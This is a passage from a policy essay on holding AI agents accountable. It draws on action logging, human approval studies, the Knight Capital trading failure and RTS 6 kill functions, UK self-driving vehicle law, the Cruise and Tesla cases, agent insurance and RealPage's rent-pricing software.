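An action log must be readable by people outside the company that made it. For each purchase, it could record the request, the quote, the rule that applied, the running total and the person who approved the order. A common format would let an auditor match the buyer's log with the seller's. The company should prevent anyone from deleting entries, as IMDA advises, and record exactly what the approver saw. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that an approval given in the chat tool Slack has uncertain legal effect and is weaker evidence than a formal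 one.

Hacker and Holweg object that logging every step of an agent's work would consume enormous amounts of storage and energy. IMDA addresses this by prioritising high-risk actions such as payments and database changes. This is a sensible way to limit storage, but it may omit the harmless-looking search that explains a bad purchase. More logs also help only if a person or other software can find the important entries in them. Kolt (2026) warns that conventional monitoring may not work for agents that act at great speed and scale, and argues for new technical and legal infrastructure.

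### The privacy objection

A permanent identifier and a detailed log would make an agent accountable, but they would also make its user easy to track. A personal agent might book a clinic appointment, order medicine and write to an employer. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* observes that agents move data between contexts that people would ordinarily keep separate. If the clinic, the pharmacy and the employer all saw the same identifier, they could combine their records on the user. A thief who stole the full log would find all of this activity in one place.

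One reply is to give the agent a different identifier for each organisation it deals with. A trusted body would keep a register linking these identifiers to the responsible person and disclose that link only for a valid legal claim. The pharmacy could then check that the agent had authority to pay without learning who its user was, unless it needed the name for another reason. The trusted body could still identify the user, and its register would be an attractive target for hackers and governments.

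Another option is to keep personal data out of the log. Terminal 3's payroll agent never receives salaries or bank details. It works with reference numbers while the secure hardware handles the sensitive data. An auditor could use such a log to check that every payment stayed within its limit, and would need separate permission to see who received the money. Reference numbers give weaker protection in a small company, where the date and type of a payment may identify someone. Short retention periods would reduce the risk, but an injured third party may discover the harm only after the log has been deleted.

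Businesses have a weaker claim to anonymity than individuals. A reasonable compromise would be to require a company's agents to identify the company openly and to let personal agents use separate identifiers.

### What deployed agents provide

Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents, using public documents up to 31 December 2025 and without testing the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The table compares some of the results with IMDA's recommendations.

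| IMDA's recommendation | What the public documents showed |
|---|---|
| Be able to stop the agent | 20 agents had a documented way to pause or stop; 4 others ran autonomously without one |
| Record its actions | 10 provided detailed action traces; 6 showed only summarised reasoning |
| Make it identifiable | 7 published stable technical identifiers for websites to check; 6 presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser |
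| Tell people it is an AI | 21 had no documented practice of doing so by default |
| Isolate risky work | 9 documented a sandbox or similar isolation |
| Test the agent as a whole | 4 had a published safety report on the agent itself, not only on its model |

Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were empty. A company may have a safeguard and not publish it, and some products have changed since the end of 2025, so an empty entry does not prove that a safeguard is missing. But a small business choosing an agent has to rely on much the same public documents.

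These results suggest that IMDA's recommendations are feasible but that many companies do not follow them, or do not show that they do. Each safeguard in the table already existed in at least a few products on the market. Anthropic's Claude Code had public information for all eight safety entries, while two other agents had it for only one. Voluntary guidance has little effect on a company that sees no advantage in disclosure. Large customers and governments could require these features in their contracts when they buy agents.

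### Whether human approval works

Approval steps depend more on human behaviour than any other part of the framework. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

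The developers set limits before starting an agent, planned the work with it and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it in real time, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it worked. Several said an agent was hard to correct midway once it had gone wrong, and one preferred to stop it and start again.

Reviewing the result was the most common topic, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts developers used. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. The last shortcut is the most worrying for approval rules, because reviewers stop checking the work in which they are least able to notice an error. One developer instead read and approved every line, because colleagues would ask exactly how the code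 worked.

The study is small and does not measure how many errors the developers missed. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made skipping live monitoring more reasonable. Still, they were experienced users at well-funded companies, and a busy office manager is unlikely to check an agent more carefully. Better evidence is scarce. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reviews the tests of Magentic-UI, a research prototype that asks people to approve risky actions, and concludes that they do not show whether such supervision stays effective over long periods or with many tasks.

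To guard against approval by habit, IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate or very fast approvals may mean that nobody is really checking. But the rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own. If 2 of every 100 orders are wrong, a careful manager rejects 2% and a careless one rejects none. In a single month, that difference could easily be chance. As the agent improves, the two managers become even harder to tell apart.

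Planting known errors, as suggested above for Colorado, would measure attention directly. A manager would be a real safeguard if they caught 18 of 20 faulty orders, but not if they caught 5. The same test could show whether the people assigned under the AI Act's oversight article can do what is expected of them.

The number of approval requests also matters. If the purchasing agent places 300 orders a month and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all would take 15 hours. Checking only the 30 that are large or unusual would take an hour and a half, which makes careful review more realistic. Tencent's coding agent reduces requests in a riskier way, by applying a user's approval of a command to the whole project. The software requests approval again if a later command looks suspicious, but this safeguard works only if the software detects the danger.

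A company should therefore block outright any action that could cause a loss it could not survive, rather than rely on human approval to prevent it. It should use approval only for cases where a person knows something the agent does not, such as whether the office needs ten chairs. IMDA also advises that the system refuse an action by default when no supervisor is available.

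## Trading rules on limits, testing and stopping an algorithm

Many of the controls that IMDA only recommends are already compulsory for trading software. An algorithm can send thousands of orders to a stock exchange before a person could approve one, so regulators in the US and EU let it act alone but require limits, tests and a way to stop it. Much trading software follows rules that programmers wrote in advance, so it is not an AI agent. But it acts directly on the world as an agent does, so it is useful evidence about how to control actions that no person approves first, though weaker evidence about systems that choose their own methods.

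### The Knight Capital failure

In 2012 the US broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against Knight, describes how the router failed on 1 August 2012.

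Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test whether the function still worked. In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

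On 1 August the eighth server ran Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept trading for orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails identifying the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading had gone wrong, staff had no procedure for disconnecting the router. They tried to repair the router while it was running and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began running Power Peg too.

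Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million per minute. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but nothing blocked new orders when the account passed that limit. The monitoring screen showed the positions but not the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it.

An automatic block would have prevented most of Knight's loss. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, so they grew by about $2.5 million per second on average and would have reached the $2 million limit within a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which would be $140,000 on $2 million. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million. These figures are rough, because the router did not trade at a constant pace and large positions cost more to unwind. Orders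 already on their way to an exchange could also have taken Knight past the limit, unless the software counted them as soon as it sent them.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty equalled about 70 seconds of Knight's trading losses. The money went to the US Treasury rather than to other traders who had dealt at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

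### The US Market Access Rule

The SEC's Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, already covered this kind of failure. The SEC (2013) called the Knight case its first enforcement action under the rule.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through that access. A broker's controls must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders outside set ranges of price or size.

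These financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A hedge fund that trades through a broker therefore cannot raise its own limit. A broker may let a customer that is also a registered broker perform some regulatory checks, but the first broker remains responsible for them.

The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The controls only have to be "reasonably designed", so a loss alone does not prove a violation.

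Knight had carried out reviews, but no reviewer considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The first review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. When another Knight system mistakenly used test data in live trading in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight fixed only that fault. Its chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that it did not cover whether the controls themselves complied.

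A yearly review of an AI agent could fail in the same way if the reviewer starts from a list of safeguards. The reviewer would do better to start from the worst thing the agent could do with its permissions and ask what would stop it.

### RTS 6 and the kill function

The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises compliance.

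| Stage | What a trading firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before release | Test the algorithm away from live trading; limit its orders, positions and number of exchanges; have a designated person authorise it |
| While it trades | Block orders above set prices, values or sizes; monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| After trades | Compare its own records with those of exchanges and brokers |
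| Before a material change | Have a designated person review the change, and record who made and approved it |
| Every year | Assess its own compliance, correct any deficiencies, and test its systems at twice the highest volume of the past six months |

Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor the algorithm. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 before a five-second alert arrived, and another $20 million if staff had then taken two minutes to respond. Alerts therefore cannot replace automatic blocks. RTS 6 also requires a throttle, which switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee restarts it. A throttle would have suited Knight's fault well because it works even if nobody has predicted the cause.

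The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. It must know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one algorithm without stopping everything. Compliance staff must always be able to reach someone who can use the function. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and must test its shutdown arrangements every year. The kill function does not undo completed trades, so if Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have held the positions it had built up by then.

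A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for it, and must have enough knowledge and documentation to comply with the trading rules. Applied to AI agents, this requirement would give suppliers a commercial reason to disclose more. It would also prevent many small companies from using agents, because they lack the bargaining power to obtain the documents from suppliers.

### How well firms comply

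The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published in August 2025, covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment and the evidence behind it, then examined some areas more closely in meetings.

The law firm CMS reports that most of the firms understood their obligations, but compliance varied significantly even after allowing for the size and complexity of their trading. Some self-assessments did not address every part of RTS 6, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* adds that some policies were out of date, and that the FCA had raised concerns about algorithmic trading before. However, A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls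 under MiFID* (2025) notes that the quality of self-assessments had improved. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) confirms that the regulator followed up with two firms by using attestations, which are formal commitments to make the required progress.

The review was small and relied heavily on documents, so it cannot show how often algorithms malfunction or how many failures the rules have prevented. But these were specialist firms with their own money at stake, and the rules had applied to them for more than seven years, so an ordinary company is unlikely to assess its agents more thoroughly. The FCA was at least able to ask every firm for a self-assessment, whereas New York City waited for complaints about hiring tools.

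### Senior managers and the Mills Review

UK financial law also holds individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm assigns each key area of its business to a named manager, whom the FCA must approve. A formal statement sets out the manager's responsibilities, and the manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in that area.

This may deter misconduct better than fines alone, because a company can treat a fine as a business cost. Knight's penalty, for example, was less than 3% of its loss. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills for the FCA's board, makes this argument about firms that might put growth ahead of safety in a race to adopt AI. It covers retail finance, such as savings, loans and insurance. Wholesale markets were outside its scope, according to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*.

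Mills describes five human roles, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who watches while AI acts within agreed limits. The Senior Managers Regime works well when AI only assists or recommends. It is harder to apply when AI prepares actions for a human to approve, and hardest when the human only observes. A manager is still formally accountable then, but the regulator may be unable to tell who was responsible in practice, or the manager may be unable to exercise "meaningful human control". Mills attributes this potential gap to opaque systems and drifting models, and also points to firms' dependence on outside suppliers.

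The duty to take reasonable steps contributes to the gap, because a manager who could not have foreseen an agent's action may have met it, much as in negligence. RTS 6 reduces this problem in trading by listing many of the steps firms must take. If a firm releases an algorithm without position limits, the FCA does not have to show that anyone foresaw the particular fault. Managers responsible for a bank's AI agents do not yet have a comparable list.

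Mills recommends that the FCA clarify what reasonable steps involve. Firms would also have to show that they test AI in operation and can detect when it moves outside expected bounds. No firm that responded to the review wanted to change the accountability model. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects clarification and a paper on good and poor practice rather than a new regime. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee had criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" to AI, Computer Weekly reported. Mills' advice to monitor the transition to autonomous systems could prolong that approach unless the guidance comes soon.

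Reed and colleagues suggest judging an AI system by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This test would help a regulator decide whether a single decision was acceptable, but it is less useful for rapid, repeated errors, because a human broker who misunderstood 212 orders could not have made 4 million trades.

### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

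Trading suits these controls unusually well. A firm can measure its exposure in a single unit, money, using prices that update constantly. Every order passes through a gateway where software can block it, and exchanges and brokers keep records that the firm can check against its own.

An agent that handles complaints for an online pharmacy, by contrast, might issue refunds, email customers, edit their accounts and ask a courier to collect goods. The pharmacy can limit refunds to £2,000 a day and emails to 500 a day. But one email that reveals a customer's illness to an employer may do more harm than 500 badly worded ones. There is no standard way to convert a disclosed illness or a deleted account into pounds, so the software has no overall total at which to stop. The pharmacy would need several separate limits, and the agent could do serious harm while staying within all of them.

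The agent's actions also don't pass through a single gateway. Refunds go through a payment provider, emails through a mail server and collections through the courier's website. The pharmacy could route all of these through one checking program, as it would to enforce limits on the agent's permissions, but that program could not control what the courier's own software did next. The courier also has no general duty to share its records in real time, so the pharmacy may be unable to check its own log against them.

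Many agents are easier to control than trading algorithms in one respect, because they work slowly enough for a person to intervene. The pharmacy would not lose $10 million in a minute. But a slow error may never trigger an alert, whereas Knight's senior staff noticed the growing positions as soon as the market opened.

Limits at individual firms can also miss harm that arises from their combined behavior. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may adopt the same strategy without coordination, which could move markets faster than human herding does. Pricing algorithms that settle on high prices together pose a related problem. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, but no equivalent could pause all the agents using email or the web.

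### Controls that other agents could use now

Hard limits work wherever an action has a price or can be counted. Software should count an action when the agent starts it, as RTS 6 requires for orders, and should pause an agent that repeats an action unusually often. It might pause the pharmacy's agent after 20 refunds in an hour until a named employee restarts it.

Staged release can also work for an AI agent, if each stage limits the agent's real effects. Knight released its code to a few servers at a time, but no orders used it until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not reveal the fault. The pharmacy could start with 50 real customers and refunds of up to £20. Success would provide less assurance than it does for a fixed algorithm, so the pharmacy should loosen the limits slowly and tighten them again after a major change.

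A named officer could authorise the release, set the limits and sign the yearly review. This person needs the power to switch the agent off without persuading the managers who benefit from its use. The signed review should report test results, such as how long the agent took to stop, because a general assurance can mean little, as Knight's certificate shows.

To stop an agent, a company has to revoke its credentials, cancel its queued actions and halt any helper agents it has started. Regular drills can measure the time between the decision to stop and the agent's last action. Staff should practise stopping the agent before they look for the cause, whereas Knight's staff looked for the cause first. They also need a plan for unfinished work, since the agent may, for example, have refunded a customer but not yet arranged for a courier to collect the goods.

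### Infrastructure that agents still lack

The Market Access Rule relies on a broker that passes the trader's orders to the exchange and is accountable to the SEC for them. Most agents have no such intermediary. Payment providers come closest to filling this role. Mills reports that they are developing spending controls, tokens that identify an agent, and records that link each payment to the customer's consent. The law could require payment providers to enforce an agent's spending limit and to let only the customer change it, through a channel the agent cannot use. Email and cloud companies could enforce similar limits on messages and deletions, but this would give a few large companies a lot of power over which agents can operate.

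Even finance lacks much of what it needs to govern agents. Mills points out that existing payment rules assume a human approves each payment, and that agents need a verifiable identity and a mandate that the customer can revoke. The review recommends that the FCA lead the development of a framework for authorising and identifying agents and holding someone accountable for them. Other sectors would also need ways to measure harm that has no price.

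Supervisors would need faster access as well. Reed and colleagues propose giving human reviewers real-time access to an AI system's logs and possibly the authority to suspend its use. RTS 6 already requires that regulators and exchanges be able to reach a trading firm's monitoring staff whenever its algorithms are sending orders. An authority that saw an unknown agent causing damage might not know whom to call. A register linking each business agent to a staffed emergency contact would be a relatively easy first step, because it would not require a common measure of harm or a single gateway.

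## Self-driving vehicles and the company that answers for the driving

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows a vehicle to drive itself only if a named company has accepted responsibility for how it drives. The Act also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for driving they do not control. Britain has not yet authorised any vehicle under the Act. Evidence of what happens after crashes comes mainly from the United States, where one company misled its regulators and a jury divided the blame for a death between a driver and a manufacturer.

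### Authorising a vehicle to drive itself

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. The transport secretary authorises particular features of a vehicle and specifies where and in what conditions each may operate. A car might therefore drive itself on motorways but need a human driver in a city centre.

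| Role | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity: the company that stands behind the vehicle | Keeping the vehicle safe and legal for as long as the authorisation lasts |
| Licensed operator: required where nobody in the vehicle is in charge, as in a driverless taxi | Detecting and responding to problems during a journey |
| User-in-charge: a person who could take control but is not driving | Taking over on request, paying tolls, parking legally and being fit to drive |

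The self-driving entity must be competent, reputable and financially sound, and a public register links it to the vehicle. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the vehicle commits a "traffic infraction". The Act disregards the hypothetical driver's state of mind, so nobody has to attribute an intention to the software. The transport secretary can then order the entity to prevent a repeat, compensate road users or pay a penalty, and can suspend the authorisation during an enquiry.

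A user-in-charge commits no offence because of how the vehicle drives itself. If the user has to take over, the vehicle must give a warning they can perceive, and it must keep driving safely while they prepare. The immunity ends with the warning period, but the vehicle must still deal safely with a user's failure to respond. Users also lose the immunity if they tamper with the equipment to make it work outside its authorised area.

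### The standard of a careful and competent driver

The Act requires a public statement of the principles for judging whether a vehicle is safe enough. The draft statement, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at the level of "careful and competent human drivers". This is higher than the standard of the average driver, who may be tired, distracted or drunk. The draft's ten principles mostly describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and obeying emergency services.

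Some people wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because early fleets will be too small for anyone to prove that they meet one. A rough calculation supports the decision. Great Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower than that. Fifteen cars covering 100 miles a day each would need about 1,100 years. Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner because they are more common.

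The department cites research by the US robotaxi company Waymo, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. This is strong evidence about Waymo's cars in the cities where they drove. But the department treats it as a comparison with average drivers, while its own draft asks for comparison with unimpaired, attentive drivers in Great Britain. The London Assembly Transport Committee, in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), was also unconvinced that results from US cities would necessarily apply to London.

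### Candour and investigation without blame

The regulator relies on information from companies, so the 2024 Act makes it a crime for a company to give the transport secretary false or misleading safety information or to withhold information it must provide. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. It may have to nominate an employee to be responsible for the information, and that employee can also be guilty, as can a senior manager who consented to the offence. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or 14 if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

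The transport secretary must also monitor the performance of authorised vehicles and publish a report every year. Regulations can require police and local authorities to report incidents, so the government does not have to depend on what companies disclose.

Separate inspectors investigate what caused an incident but not who was to blame. They can demand evidence and interview witnesses before the police do. Their reports may include facts from which a reader could infer blame, but may not give an opinion on it. The purpose is to learn from accidents, as in aviation. People may still hesitate to speak openly, because the Act leaves it to later regulations whether courts can use the reports as evidence.

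### The insurer pays first

Prosecution does not compensate victims, so the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. An injured cyclist would not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect. The insurer would pay and could then recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer. Clyde & Co's *Automated Vehicles on UK Roads* (2025) calls this "quasi-strict liability".

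The arrangement moves the technical dispute to two companies that can afford experts, although the insurer may struggle to recover its money if the fault lies in behaviour the vehicle learned after sale. Under one of the 2018 Act's exceptions, the insurer does not have to compensate the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the vehicle drive itself when this was not appropriate.

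The 2018 Act applies only to vehicles on an official list. The list was empty in June 2026, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) of the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

### Implementation in 2026

The government plans to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027. It cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the safety principles. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026), a ministerial statement, scheduled the draft principles for Parliament in 2027.

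Under a part of the Act already in force, companies have been able to apply since 15 May 2026 for permits to carry passengers in driverless pilot services. For a taxi-like service in London, the government also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. According to The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May*, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the process by September.

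Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under ordinary private-hire licences. Each of their 15 cars has a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible even while the software drives. Under the 2024 Act, the driver would not be legally responsible for how the software drives in vehicles that pass the Act's test.

### Crash reports in the United States

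The United States relies more on reporting after a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains that a crash can count if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore cannot avoid reporting a crash just because its software switched off shortly before the collision.

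NHTSA issued the third and latest known amendment to its crash-reporting rules in April 2025, and it took effect that June, according to the Department of Transportation. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the vehicle needed towing. They must still report it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the programme but argued that the government should have strengthened it. In 2026 NHTSA consulted on extending and modifying the reporting again.

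A regulator can use crash reports to find a recurring fault, but cannot calculate a crash rate without also knowing how far the vehicles drove. The same would be true of AI agents. Ten wrongful payments could be a poor result for an agent that made 200 payments and a good one for an agent that made two million.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

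Cruise's written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. Its staff met officials the next day and tried to show them a video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that poor internet connections had interfered with the video in some meetings and that staff had not pointed out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

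| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement, in which Cruise admitted filing a false report |

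The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was small for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, and it stopped driverless operations across the country. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, although it cited cost and competition as the reasons.

The British offences would address this conduct more directly, since a manager who agreed to a false report could go to prison. The 14-year maximum would probably not have applied to the San Francisco crash, because the omission came afterwards. It could have applied if another robotaxi had then dragged someone in the same way.

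The Cruise case also suggests that a duty to report works best when the regulator can check the report against evidence from another source and can withdraw the company's permit to operate. The EU AI Act requires incident reports for high-risk systems, but most office agents need no permit, so their suppliers have less to lose.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

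Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

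Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the case was pending in August 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber's coalition argues that the verdict would expand product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt non-standard features. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects to imposing punitive damages on Tesla when the jury blamed the driver more than the company.

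British law would have treated McGee as an ordinary driver, without immunity, because Autopilot needs a human to watch the road and so could not pass the self-driving test. The 2024 Act tries to stop drivers from confusing driver assistance with self-driving by reserving certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles and prohibiting marketing likely to confuse people about what a vehicle can do by itself.

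The jury did not divide the fault until more than six years after the crash. Many AI agents resemble Autopilot in that the supplier advertises how much they can do alone, while its terms make the customer responsible for checking the results. A clear legal line would require the supplier either to accept responsibility for unsupervised work or to tell customers plainly that they must supervise.

### The same exchange for an AI agent

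Suppose a bakery uses an agent to pay its bills. Under a similar law, the agent's developer could apply for authorisation for it to pay invoices from known suppliers, up to £5,000 each, without supervision. The developer, not the bakery's owner, would answer for any wrong payment within those limits. The owner would still have to give the agent accurate records and respond to warnings. If the agent asked for help while the owner was asleep, the agent would have to hold the payment.

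This would partly solve the problem of a divided supply chain. Nobody would have to work out after an accident which of five companies knew most, because one of them would already have volunteered to answer for the driving. But smaller developers might not be able to meet the financial requirements, which could leave the market to a few large companies.

A law that releases the owner from liability also has to provide a reliable way to compensate anyone the agent harms. If the agent wrongly told the bakery's customers that a flour supplier was bankrupt, the supplier would be worse off under a law that protected the owner but provided no insurer or solvent developer to pay. The 2024 Act's immunity covers only criminal offences, and the 2018 Act deals separately with compensation.

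Driving is easier to authorise than the work of a general agent because a car can only move, stop and signal, even though it meets many different situations. A general agent might pay an invoice and then negotiate a lease. Regulators could authorise each task separately, as the 2024 Act does with a vehicle's features, and require software to block the rest. An agent that could do anything its user asked would have no limit comparable to the roads on which a vehicle is authorised to drive.

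Careful driving also has a public standard, developed through traffic law, driving tests and the Highway Code. Some agents could be held to a professional standard, such as that of a careful bookkeeper. But no such standard exists for "running my business", and human standards are poorly suited to judging rapid, repeated errors like those in automated trading.

Harm from driving is usually visible, because a crash leaves damaged vehicles, witnesses and often a police report. The flour supplier, by contrast, might notice only that orders had fallen and never learn why. Banks and email providers would see only part of what an agent did, but they could report incidents independently, much as police and local authorities can under the 2024 Act.

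Enforcement would also be harder for AI agents than for vehicles. The 2024 Act makes it a crime to use a vehicle on the road with neither a driver nor authorised, licensed oversight, and police can seize the vehicle, but anyone can run an unauthorised agent on a laptop. A law could instead require banks to accept unsupervised payments only from authorised agents. A voluntary scheme might also attract developers, since customers would prefer an agent whose developer accepted the blame.

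### Compulsory insurance for agents

Motor insurance is compulsory in Great Britain, so the 2018 Act can usually rely on an insurer to pay. General agents have no such system, and copying the motor rules would not provide one. The Act covers injury and property damage, but an agent is more likely to cause pure economic loss, such as the flour supplier's lost orders, for which an insurer under the same rules might owe nothing.

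Faults shared by many agents are also hard to insure. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same agent, and each has a 1% chance per year of a £20,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about £2 million a year and will rarely pay much more. If they all come from one faulty update with a 1% chance of happening each year, the average is still £2 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £200 million in a year when it happens. Self-driving fleets share this problem, though a regulator can take a whole fleet off the road by suspending its authorisation.

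In 2020, the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, with strict liability of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or certain economic losses. The European Commission did not adopt the idea. In July 2025, Andrea Bertolini's study for the Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, again recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. This operator would resemble the British self-driving entity, except that the law would assign the responsibility. The closest parallel to the British model of licensing is the Mills Review's 2026 proposal for a framework to authorise agents in finance.

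Voluntary insurance for AI agents has started to appear. In July 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, launched a business that combines this insurance with audits against its own standard. An insurer that pays for failures has good reason to check agents carefully, but a company that both sells the cover and writes the standard has a reason not to make the standard too strict. Other insurers are more cautious. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

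A legal duty to insure would achieve little if nobody sold suitable cover, so it could sensibly start with narrow tasks that insurers already understand. Chartered accountants in the UK must carry insurance against professional mistakes, which covers clients' financial losses. The law could require a developer seeking authorisation for an unsupervised bookkeeping agent to buy similar cover, extended to third parties such as the flour supplier.

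## Pricing algorithms and harm that no single decision causes

Pricing software can do harm by making thousands of rents slightly too high for years, even though each rent looks ordinary by itself. Unlike a crash, this harm has no single victim, time or place. Chan and colleagues expected more agentic systems to cause this kind of delayed, systemic harm. If software adds $30 a month to the rent of 10,000 apartments, the households together lose $3.6 million a year, but each loses only $360, which is too little to justify a lawsuit.

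### How RealPage's software set rents

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software for pricing rented apartments. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how RealPage's AIRM and YieldStar programs work. They collect confidential records from the software landlords use to manage their buildings, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. AIRM's models estimate how likely a prospective tenant is to apply and how likely a current tenant is to renew. The software uses these estimates, along with data from competing buildings, to recommend a rent. Landlords can refuse a recommendation or let the software accept it automatically.

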